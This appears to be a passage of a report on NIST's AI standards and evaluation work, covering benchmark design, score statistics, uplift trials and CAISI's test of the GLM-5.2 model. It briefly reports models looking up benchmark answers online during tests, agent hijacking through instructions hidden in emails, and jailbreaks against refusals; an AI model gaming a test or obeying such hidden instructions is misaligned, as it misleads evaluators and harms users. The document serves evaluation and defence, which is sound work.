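The work has changed less than the name. It still covers misinformation, for example, although the AI Action Plan had told NIST to remove references to it from the AI RMF. BENGAL, however, treats misinformation as a problem for intelligence analysts who use language models.

Any organisation, domestic or foreign, may apply to join the NIST consortium if it can contribute expertise, products, data or models, but individuals can't join on their own. Members sign a research agreement with NIST that names each person taking part. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* limits their public statements about the consortium to a set paragraph, which includes a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse their products. To publish anything further about it, such as an op-ed, they must send NIST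 the draft for clearance.

These rules make it harder for a company to use its membership as an advertisement, but also for the public to find out what the consortium does. FedScoop reported in May that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST expected the work to resume in earnest in August 2026.

Critics often say that large companies dominate such groups. The membership list is not enough to judge this, because the 280 members may have very unequal influence. A large developer can send specialists to all six groups and offer models and data that few others have, while a small charity may have one person who can attend only occasionally. Large developers can also influence a text before the public sees it. NIST said that the practices in the benchmark draft reflected the center's experience working with "leading U.S. AI organizations".

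Researchers could roughly check this influence by sorting the comment letters by sender and seeing whose requests appeared in the final text. A simple count would mislead, since a trade association may write one letter for hundreds of companies, and the Partnership on AI is a nonprofit with industry partners. Outsiders can't make even a rough count for the benchmark draft unless NIST discloses the emails.

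NIST addresses the risk that companies will dominate the process by letting anyone take part. It selects qualified consortium members on a first-come, first-served basis. For the benchmark draft, the center accepted comments in any form, even a list of bullet points, and specifically invited them from buyers and other users of test results as well as the people who run the tests. This makes commenting easier, but a company whose product is at stake still has more reason to spend weeks on it. NIST made changes to the synthetic content report that matched requests from civil society groups, which is some evidence that companies don't dominate completely, but it doesn't show whether they got more of what they wanted.

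### From guidance to a standard

Guidance can become a standard only if a standards organisation takes up the subject. NIST tries to help with a *zero draft*, a preliminary version of a standard that it prepares with outside contributors. NIST describes zero drafts as being "as thorough as possible" before they enter the process led by the private sector. The standards committee can then start by criticising a text instead of writing one from scratch.

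NIST also gives up control of a zero draft when it hands the draft to a standards committee. Committee members may rewrite a test method, remove it or prefer a rival proposal, and NIST's staff have to argue for their version like any other participant.

Some standards go to an American committee, and others go to the joint committee on AI run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National bodies vote in the joint committee, and ANSI represents the United States in ISO. NIST's experts can contribute to the American position and help with drafting, but they cannot decide the result. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. A good zero draft could save time at the beginning, but the later rounds of comments and votes would still be needed.

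Zero drafts may also broaden participation. An organisation that can't take part in years of committee meetings might still comment on one early text. How much this helps will depend on how openly NIST prepares the drafts. It has given the TEVV draft to a task group in the consortium, whose members must sign research agreements and whose records have not been public.

Industry groups can seek ISO standardisation without going through NIST. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes a specification for signed records of where content came from, was already doing so when NIST finished its synthetic content report. NIST described the specification and suggested further analysis of its security, but it did not write the specification and would not be the body approving the standard.

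### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

In February 2026 the center began a larger effort on AI agents. Developers need common rules so that agents from different companies can work together, and businesses need to know which agent did something and who had authorised it. ANSI (2026) reported that the initiative aimed to build public confidence in agents and help them operate securely across different systems. NIST divided the work into three strands:

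1. Help industry develop standards for agents, and support US leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Help open-source communities develop and maintain protocols, the shared rules by which agents exchange information.
3. Conduct research on the security and identity of agents.

NIST set a deadline of 9 March for replies to its request for information on agent security and 20 March for submissions for listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption, according to Pillsbury (2026). The law firm advised institutions to take part early because the standards might later influence purchasing requirements and the decisions of financial supervisors. Although anyone can respond, companies with lawyers who follow such deadlines have an advantage.

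The third deadline, 2 April, was for a concept paper on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. A concept paper comes before the guidance and lets NIST find out whether companies want the project and what it should cover.

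Fisher and Booth, who co-wrote the concept paper, later published blog posts on the subject. In *Back to the Future*, published on 27 August, Fisher (2026) argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. Two months later, nearly nine months after the concept paper, Booth (2026) discussed design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The November draft on attacks against AI systems is also relevant to the third strand. These texts can help developers now, but none of them is an agreed standard.

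Critics say this process is slower than the technology. Their best example is the AI RMF, which took two years and was published two months after ChatGPT appeared. The framework was general enough to remain useful, but NIST took another 18 months to publish its profile for generative AI. The synthetic content report took only 11 months, but anyone choosing a detection tool would still have had to check whether newer generators had made its accuracy figures obsolete.

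NIST has responded by publishing more preliminary material and revising it later. For example, the benchmark draft contains what the center calls "preliminary best practices", which testers could use while the center was still collecting comments. This approach works best for advice that goes out of date slowly, such as how to choose a test and report its results. It works less well for a list of known attacks, which needs frequent new editions, or for protocols, because companies may build products around their own versions before a committee agrees on a common one.

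## What the guidance says about testing AI models

NIST has written five documents about testing AI models, and by December 2026 only one of them was final. The table lists four of them in roughly the order an evaluator would need them. The fifth, on misuse, is older, and NIST seems to have stopped work on it.

| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 200-2 | Designing an evaluation around an organisation's needs | Initial public draft, August 2026; comments closed |
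| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Initial public draft, January 2026; comments closed |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of benchmark scores | Final, February 2026 |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | Initial public draft, November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Managing the misuse of powerful models | Second public draft, January 2025; no final version announced |

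### Designing an evaluation

NIST wrote AI 200-2 for every kind of AI, from simple statistical models to agents, so it could hardly prescribe particular tests. The draft instead gives organisations a method for designing their own assessment, which NIST calls a *TEVV-Athlon*. The organisation tests its system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", and the Blocks relate to the concepts it wants to measure. The method has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names as follows:

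1. Articulate and organize: the organisation states its objectives and plans the evaluation around them.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and builds the tests.
3. Apply and measure: it runs the tests.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: it interprets the results so that someone can make a decision.

NIST constructs an example TEVV-Athlon in the draft. The bank that wants a model to sort loan applications can also illustrate how the parts fit together. In the first stage, the bank might decide that it needs to know whether the model is accurate, whether it treats similar applicants alike, and whether loan officers notice its mistakes. It could then build an Event for each question. In the first, the model sorts 2,000 old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows, and a scoring program (the Tool) produces data on accuracy (the Block). In the second, the bank resubmits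 the same applications with only the applicants' first names changed and compares each pair of results. In the third, officers review applications in which the bank has planted wrong recommendations, and a log records how many they catch.

The bank has to read these results together. A model that is right 95% of the time looks good in the first Event, but if officers catch only one in ten of its mistakes, the bank should expect about 45 wrong decisions per 1,000 applications, compared with 50 if nobody checked. It might then retrain its officers before spending money on a better model.

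NIST also warns in the draft about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers who tune a system to a benchmark may raise its score without improving the system. According to Marks, NIST's answer is to combine several kinds of evaluation and to test systems in real use.

Because the framework is flexible, two banks could follow all four stages and get results that nobody can compare, and a vendor could build its assessment around what its product does well. Marks, who advises companies on risk, regards the flexibility as part of the framework's value. He suggests that buyers ask what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose those measurements, what limited the results, and what they didn't test. Those questions would expose a weak evaluation, but they wouldn't help much with ranking ten vendors' products if each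 vendor had designed its own tests. A buyer needs a common benchmark for that.

### Choosing and running a benchmark

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In an automated evaluation, software, often another language model, marks the answers. Because this takes few resources, NIST thinks it may suit organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports NIST's view that the method works best for structured, stable tasks with answers that software can check. It works less well for tasks that are subjective, change over time or have people taking part.

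Under the draft of AI 800-2, an evaluator first writes down how someone will use the results and what capability, or *construct*, the test is supposed to measure. NIST has complained that many evaluators don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. "Ability to answer graduate-level chemistry questions without looking anything up" is a much better construct than "skill at chemistry", which could mean many things. The evaluator then records whether each benchmark measures the construct directly or is only a proxy for it. Multiple-choice questions would directly measure question-answering ability, but would be a weak proxy for work in a laboratory.

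The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, gives more detailed advice on this step. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, the center founded the network in November 2024. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on AI 800-2 and is for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not develop. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 July.

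The network advises evaluators to read some of the test questions themselves where they can, and to check several properties of a benchmark before using it:

- Difficulty. If all the best models score 97% or more, the benchmark is "saturated" and can no longer separate them.
- Size and variety. A larger set of questions gives a more precise score, and a varied set is less likely to share some quirk that helps or hurts a model.
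- Contamination. Questions that were in a model's training data can inflate its score.
- Baselines. A score of 10% could be impressive or dismal, and evaluators need human results to tell which.

The purpose also affects which metric to use. The network gives the example of software for screening job applicants. An employer that fears missing good people should measure *recall*, the share of strong candidates whom the software picks. An employer with little time for interviews may care more about *precision*, the share of the software's picks who turn out to be strong. The same product can have high recall and low precision.

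The next step is to set the protocol, which covers everything the evaluator does during the test, including the wording of the prompts, the tools a model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring. These choices can change a result by more than the difference between two models. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, an evaluator who allows one attempt will report a score of about 20%. An evaluator who allows ten independent attempts and counts the best will report about 89%, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Both scores are correct, but a reader needs to know how many attempts were allowed to interpret them.

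NIST gives four principles for designing the protocol: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. External validity means that the test conditions resemble those in which people will use the model. Performance optimisation, which evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually call *elicitation*, means adjusting prompts and settings to get a model's best performance. This can conflict with comparability, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another.

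The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science deals with this conflict by treating marking and prompting separately. Evaluators should mark every model's answers in the same way, but whether they should also use identical prompts depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how a particular prompt works on two models should keep it fixed, while an evaluator looking for the limit of a model's abilities should let the prompt vary. Doing too little to draw out those abilities makes a model look weaker than it is, but doing too much can fit the prompts to the test questions, so that the score is of little use in predicting how the model would do on others. The network therefore wants evaluators to record every change they made, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

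Smith considers internet access one of the most important settings because a model that can search the web may find the answers there. The center's testers have caught models doing this. The network recommends checking automated marking against human judgements on a representative sample of answers. It also warns that evaluators who have decided to automate marking may come to favour whatever software can mark easily.

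Bugs in tests are common enough that NIST's draft covers debugging separately. In a simple case, the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions. A model that answers every question correctly can then score no more than 95%, and a model that scores 98% has probably learned some of the key's mistakes.

In the last part of AI 800-2, which covers analysis and reporting, NIST recommends giving a confidence interval or standard error with each score and avoiding claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions and, as an emerging practice, full transcripts of what the model did. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* notes that developers, government agencies, outside testers and academics disclose information differently because they have different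 interests. For instance, a developer may be reluctant to publish transcripts of its model failing, while an academic might base a paper on them.

### How far to trust a score

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, covers the analysis in more depth and is the only final document of the five. It begins with an ambiguity in almost every published score. "The model got 50%" may refer to the questions in the benchmark or to all the questions of that kind that someone might ask, and the uncertainty is different in each case.

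Suppose a benchmark has *n* questions, and the evaluator runs the model *k* times on each. Language models partly choose their words at random, so a model may solve a question on one run and fail it on the next. Call the model's long-run chance of solving question *i* pᵢ. The two measures are then:

- *Benchmark accuracy*: the average of pᵢ over the *n* questions in the benchmark.
- *Generalized accuracy*: the average of pᵢ over the whole population of similar questions, from which the benchmark is treated as a sample.

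The best simple estimate of both is the same number, the share of all answers that were correct. The standard errors differ because two kinds of variation are involved. One is the run-to-run noise on a single question, which is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Call its average over the questions W, for "within". The other is the variance of pᵢ from question to question, B for "between". Ordinary sampling theory then gives:

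Standard error for benchmark accuracy = √(W / nk)

Standard error for generalized accuracy = √(B / n + W / nk)

The first formula doesn't include B because the questions are fixed. If the only aim is to know how the model does on these questions, the difficulty of other questions doesn't matter.

If a model always solves half of a 200-question benchmark and never solves the other half, it will score 50% every time the evaluator repeats the test. W is zero, so the standard error for benchmark accuracy is also zero. B is 0.25, because every pᵢ differs from the average by 0.5. The standard error for generalized accuracy is therefore √(0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 57%. A different set of 200 questions from the same population could easily have given 45% or 55%.

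Other models could also score 50% on this benchmark and have quite different standard errors, shown here in percentage points.

| Model's chance of solving each question | Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | Benchmark accuracy, 10 runs | Generalized accuracy, 1 run | Generalized accuracy, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for half the questions, 0% for the rest | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 80% for half the questions, 20% for the rest | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
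| 50% for every question | 3.5 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

Repeated runs therefore help a lot with an erratic model and not at all with a perfectly consistent one. To halve the 3.5 points in the first row, the evaluator would need 800 questions, because more runs on the same 200 would not reduce that figure.

Many evaluators use a simpler method, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. In the first row, this gives 3.5 points for both benchmark and generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, calls the resulting intervals valid for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide for benchmark accuracy.

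The choice can decide whether one model is clearly ahead of another. Suppose a second model, also perfectly consistent, solves 110 of the 200 questions, including 60 that the first model also solves. On this benchmark it is certainly better, by 5 points. But the second model alone solves 50 questions and the first alone solves 40, so the standard error of the difference for the wider population of questions is about 4.7 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. A buyer whose own questions will differ from the benchmark's has little reason to prefer the second model. In real data, Keller and colleagues also found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

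### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues recommend a *generalized linear mixed model*, a technique that is well established in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A basic version has one equation:

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = a + bᵢ

The left side converts a probability into a number that can take any value. On the right, *a* is the AI model's ability and bᵢ is how easy question *i* is. The analyst assumes bᵢ follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ, and estimates σ from the data. If *a* is 0, the model has a 50% chance of answering an average question correctly. Its chance is 88% on an easy question with bᵢ = 2, and 12% on a hard one with bᵢ = −2.

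In the equation, bᵢ captures differences in difficulty between questions, and any remaining variation when the model repeats the same question is run-to-run noise. To get generalized accuracy, the analyst averages the probability over the whole bell curve instead of calculating it only at the average difficulty. With *a* = 1 and σ = 2, the model has a 73% chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly, but its generalized accuracy is only about 65%, because its chances fall more on hard questions than they rise on easy ones.

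If several AI models take the same test, each can have its own *a* while they share the values of bᵢ, so every model's answers help to estimate how hard each question is. Keller and colleagues tried the technique on 22 leading language models and three well-known benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those of the older methods but had narrower confidence intervals.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the difficulty estimates showed that chemistry was harder for the models than physics or biology. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Models may struggle with different things from people, or the labels may be wrong even for people.

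The split between W and B also showed how tasks with similar average scores can differ. In BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the models scored roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The models tended to get the same result each time they answered a given table problem, but some of these problems were much harder than others. The fallacy questions were more alike in difficulty, and the models answered them less consistently. Studying the questions that the models kept getting wrong might help a developer fix the first kind of failure, but it would be less useful for the second.

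NIST acknowledges that the technique needs more assumptions than simple averaging, but notes that analysts can check some of them against the data. A bell curve would poorly fit the results of the perfectly consistent model in the earlier example, because questions the model always solves look infinitely easy and those it never solves look infinitely hard.

A more basic problem with every estimate of generalized accuracy is that the formulas treat the benchmark as a random sample from a population of similar questions, when there is no list of such questions to sample from. People write benchmark questions, often choosing ones that are hard for current models. Questions may also be related. If the 200 questions were 50 questions in four languages, and the model's success never depended on the language, the evaluator would have only 50 independent results and a standard error of 7 points instead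 of 3.5. The 3.5-point figure is best read as a minimum. It also leaves out errors in the answer key, contamination and the wording of the prompt, and NIST acknowledges in AI 800-2 that the statistical analysis may not account for prompt format.

### Accuracy and reliability

Researchers at Princeton argued in March 2026 that even a perfectly measured accuracy leaves out much of what users need to know. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on their tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in more than 500 benchmark runs. They divide reliability into four parts:

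- Consistency: whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with changes in conditions, such as a rephrased request.
- Predictability: whether its confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how much harm it does when it fails.

Consistency is close to the split between W and B. Two agents could have the same 70% accuracy but differ in consistency. One always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks and fails at the rest, while the other has a 70% chance of success at every task. If a company runs each task five times, the first agent will succeed all five times on 70% of the tasks, and the second on only about 17% (0.7⁵). The company could give the first agent the tasks it can do and leave the others to its staff, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the second agent.

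NIST had treated the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers asked it to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to add reliability as a fifth principle for designing a protocol. They also wanted it to recommend reporting the worst outcomes as well as the average, because an ordinary accuracy score counts an answer in the wrong format and a deleted database as one failure each.

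They found that agents often coped well with serious technical faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but sometimes struggled with a trivial change in the wording of a request. Reliability also improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and the researchers called their findings preliminary and their set of benchmarks limited. The criticism of accuracy doesn't depend on reliability having improved slowly, because the two imaginary agents would be just as hard to tell apart if it had improved quickly.

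One of the researchers' benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates customer service and contains grading errors. Agents looked overconfident when they confidently gave a right answer that was marked wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with checked grading, almost all the agents' predictability scores improved. The errors distorted the reliability scores more than they distorted accuracy, so evaluators who adopt the Princeton metrics need a benchmark with fewer grading errors than evaluators who only count correct answers.

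Transcripts helped Princeton University's researchers find out what went wrong. On τ-bench, the most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund, which the final scores had not shown. The researchers therefore asked NIST to consider a safety evaluation of agents meaningful only if its transcripts are released. That may be too strict, because an evaluator could let a trusted outsider read the transcripts without publishing them. This would often be more sensible for tests of cyberattacks or weapons.

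### Measuring uplift

A benchmark can show that a model can describe how to do something dangerous, but not whether an untrained person could use that information. The person might misunderstand the instructions, fail to notice an error, or already be able to find everything in a library. Measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with the model than without it, therefore requires an experiment with people. The recommendations in the center's draft on the subject, SP 2400-801, may change because NIST is still accepting comments.

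The standard design is a randomised controlled trial, as for a new medicine. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups and give both the same task and time limit, but only one group may use the AI model. If participants chose their own group, those who like AI would be more likely to choose the model, and they may also be better at computing or more willing to persist. Researchers then couldn't tell whether the model or these traits had caused any difference in results.

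If p₁ is the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. Researchers have to decide beforehand how small an uplift they want to be able to detect, because this determines how many people they need. For two groups of equal size, a common approximation is:

People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the model makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the study 80% *power*, meaning it will detect a real uplift of the chosen size four times out of five. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% requires 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04, or about 90 people per group. If 27 people succeeded in one group and 45 in the other, the estimated uplift would be 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 34. Even a study of 180 people therefore leaves a good deal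 of doubt about the size of the effect.

Smaller studies are cheaper but can mislead. With 20 people per group, the same 20-point uplift would produce a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. A developer could run such a study, find "no significant uplift" and release the model, but the study would probably have missed a large uplift if there was one. A report of no uplift therefore needs a confidence interval, which shows how large an uplift the study could not rule out.

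The choice of control group matters even more. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines uplift relative to a "status quo", such as an internet search. People can disagree about what counts as the status quo, now that more than a billion people use AI. The next table compares control groups that may use different tools, with half of the people using the new model succeeding in each case. The success rates are invented to show how the choice of control group affects the size of the study.

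| Control group may use | Control group's success rate | Uplift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what they know | 10% | 40 points | About 17 |
| Internet search without AI | 30% | 20 points | About 90 |
| Internet search and an older AI model | 45% | 5 points | About 1,560 |

All three comparisons are legitimate. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may favour the last, with the older model, because people who want to do harm can already use that model. But if each new model adds 5 points to the one before, and every study is too small to detect 5 points, a series of reassuring results could miss a large total rise. A control group without AI would measure that total, so it would be worth including one alongside the older-model group, despite the extra cost.

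It is difficult to keep the control group from using AI. Search engines put AI answers at the top of their results, and participants may have a chatbot on their phones. If a fifth of the control group secretly used a model that helped as much as the new one, the control group's success rate would rise from 30% to 34%. The apparent uplift would fall to 16 points, and the researchers would need about 145 people per group to detect it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers the methodological problems of uplift studies and possible solutions.

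Rare successes are even harder to measure. Few untrained people could make a dangerous pathogen, whatever help they had, but even a few successes might be disastrous. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 people per group, which is more than anyone is likely to recruit for weeks of laboratory work. Researchers can reduce the number of people needed by breaking the task into steps and measuring how far each person gets, but they then have to assume that progress on the early steps predicts success at the end.

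For ethical reasons, researchers can't ask people to make a real weapon, so they use a harmless task that requires similar techniques. Statistics cannot establish whether the results apply to real weapons, which is a question of external validity. Participants may also differ from attackers. Paid students, for example, may give up sooner than a determined attacker would, and they may be better educated. A study of novices provides little evidence about how much the model would help an expert, who might need help with only one difficult step.

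### The unfinished guidelines on misuse

NIST had started on this problem two years earlier with AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. AI 800-1 identifies best practices for developers managing the risk that people will deliberately use their models to cause harm, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024). NIST aimed the second draft mainly at a model's original developer, but recognised that other companies in the supply chain also have a role.

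The draft depended heavily on Executive Order 14110. It cited the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which covers models with at least "tens of billions of parameters" that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. President Trump rescinded the order almost two months before the comment period ended. The center's news list includes the second draft but no final version. NIST has not withdrawn the document and cites it in the 2026 draft on benchmarks.

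The four newer documents help evaluators find out what a model can do and how much it helps people. AI 800-1 also covered what developers should do with that information, which is not the main subject of any of the newer documents. The center has filled some related gaps. In autumn 2026 it published key practices for handling incidents during model training and evaluation, after tests at Anthropic and OpenAI had led to break-ins at other companies.

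### Pass marks and release thresholds

NIST's guidance describes methods for testing AI models but doesn't set passing scores. Marks observes that AI 200-2 has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Neither AI 800-2 nor AI 800-3 sets a score above which a model is good enough, or a level of dangerous capability at which a developer should hold a model back. The international network's advice on benchmarks excludes the interpretation of results.

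One reason is that federal policy leaves it to regulators, not NIST, to decide how much risk is acceptable. Another is that the right threshold depends on the use. The Princeton researchers point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable as an assistant to a person who checks its work, but not as a replacement for that person. If it processed 10,000 refunds a day on its own, it would get about 1,000 wrong.

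Setting a release threshold requires technical judgement and a decision about how much risk the public should accept. A 20-point uplift would be welcome in a study of school chemistry but alarming in a study of nerve agents. If a model provides both, someone has to weigh the benefit to millions of students against a small chance of many deaths. More precise measurements would help them estimate the benefit and the risk, but not decide how much risk is acceptable.

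The lack of thresholds lets a developer choose a convenient one after seeing the results. Some users of the results also need a definite answer, such as certifiers, who have to turn a score into a yes or a no. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argues that test results increasingly inform third-party credentialing, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting, and asks NIST to address evaluation for certification.

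NIST could give advice on that step without choosing the threshold. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that can solve more than 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its model solves 45% of a sample of 200. The 95% confidence interval is about 38% to 52%. The model passes if the promise refers to the score itself, but fails if the whole interval has to be below the limit. NIST could recommend that developers state, before running the test, which rule they will use.

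## How the agency tests AI models itself

NIST's center evaluates AI models itself and also advises others on their evaluations. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations of models that developers had given it, including some not yet released. Its reports on Chinese models, which it could download and test without the developers' help, are the clearest public record of its methods.

### Agreements with developers

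Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The center has renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the main terms of the agreements. The center can test models before and after public release and do joint research with the companies. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, because when a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about whether it could have carried out the request. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The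 agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

The announcement omits some terms that would matter in a dispute, such as how long before release a developer must hand over a model and what happens if the center finds something serious. It describes any changes to products as voluntary, so a company could apparently read the center's findings and release the model unchanged. The company would still get a second opinion from people who may know about threats it doesn't.

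The center also has research agreements with organisations that help it develop methods, including the data and testing company Scale AI and, according to NIST, the non-profit OpenMined.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the center finished assessing it 22 days later. The center downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the test questions. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to offer its customers the same one. To check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake had weakened the model, testers reran two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published scores and got matching results.

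CAISI chose DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models for comparison: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The American companies train their models to refuse certain requests and add separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions without the filters. The public can't get these versions, so CAISI needed the American companies' cooperation even to assess a freely available Chinese model.

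The center then chose nine capability benchmarks in cyber, software, science and mathematics. It wrote PortBench itself and keeps it private to prevent contamination.

Then came the runs. On tasks that needed tools, every model worked through the same basic agent software, which lets it take an action, see the result and decide what to do next. Most of these tasks had a budget in weighted tokens (a token is a word or part of one):

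Weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 400,000 tokens and reads 1 million different ones. Because it rereads its earlier work at every step, its total input might be 15 million tokens. It would then have used 400,000 + 230,000 + 300,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, just under PortBench's limit of 1 million. A larger budget would let a model try more approaches. The center thinks its budgets, prompts and agent software probably explain why its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

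The table gives the scores in the July 2026 report, in percent.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
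| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

All five models scored at least 95% on each of the three mathematics benchmarks, so the benchmarks were saturated. The prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did. Z.ai recommends a particular answer format for mathematics. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, but GLM-5.2 was within 3 points of every American model when the prompt included it. An evaluator who skipped the developer's instructions could have mistaken the effect of the prompt for a difference in ability.

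The differences were much larger in cyber and on PortBench. GLM-5.2 was only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 at fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified but 36 points behind on PortBench. Its developers may have tuned it to the public benchmark, or it may just be worse at longer programming jobs; the scores alone don't show which. The two Chinese models' PortBench scores differ by only 2 points, with standard errors of about 5 points, so they can't be used to rank the models.

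The center uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to combine many scores into one measure of ability. The method is closely related to the mixed model that NIST recommends in its guidance. The center then looks for an American model of similar ability. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. In cyber alone, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding.

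### Security and safeguards

The center also tested whether GLM-5.2 would resist *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. For each model, it picked the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and tested that attack on another set, so that a few lucky successes wouldn't inflate the result. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When the center's software tailored attacks to each model, they were harder to resist. GLM-5.2 withstood them better than other open-weight models but less well than the American ones.

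Its safeguards were less consistent. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious cyber purpose, even when testers added a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. That test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a long answer looks unsafe even if it is completely wrong.

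Here the center compared products as people would use them. It switched the American companies' filters back on but tested GLM-5.2 without any, as someone running a private copy would use it. Customers of Z.ai's online service might get different results. People who run their own copy can also remove the model's trained refusals, so the center treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

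### The DeepSeek assessments

The center's September 2025 assessment compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better than the DeepSeek models on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

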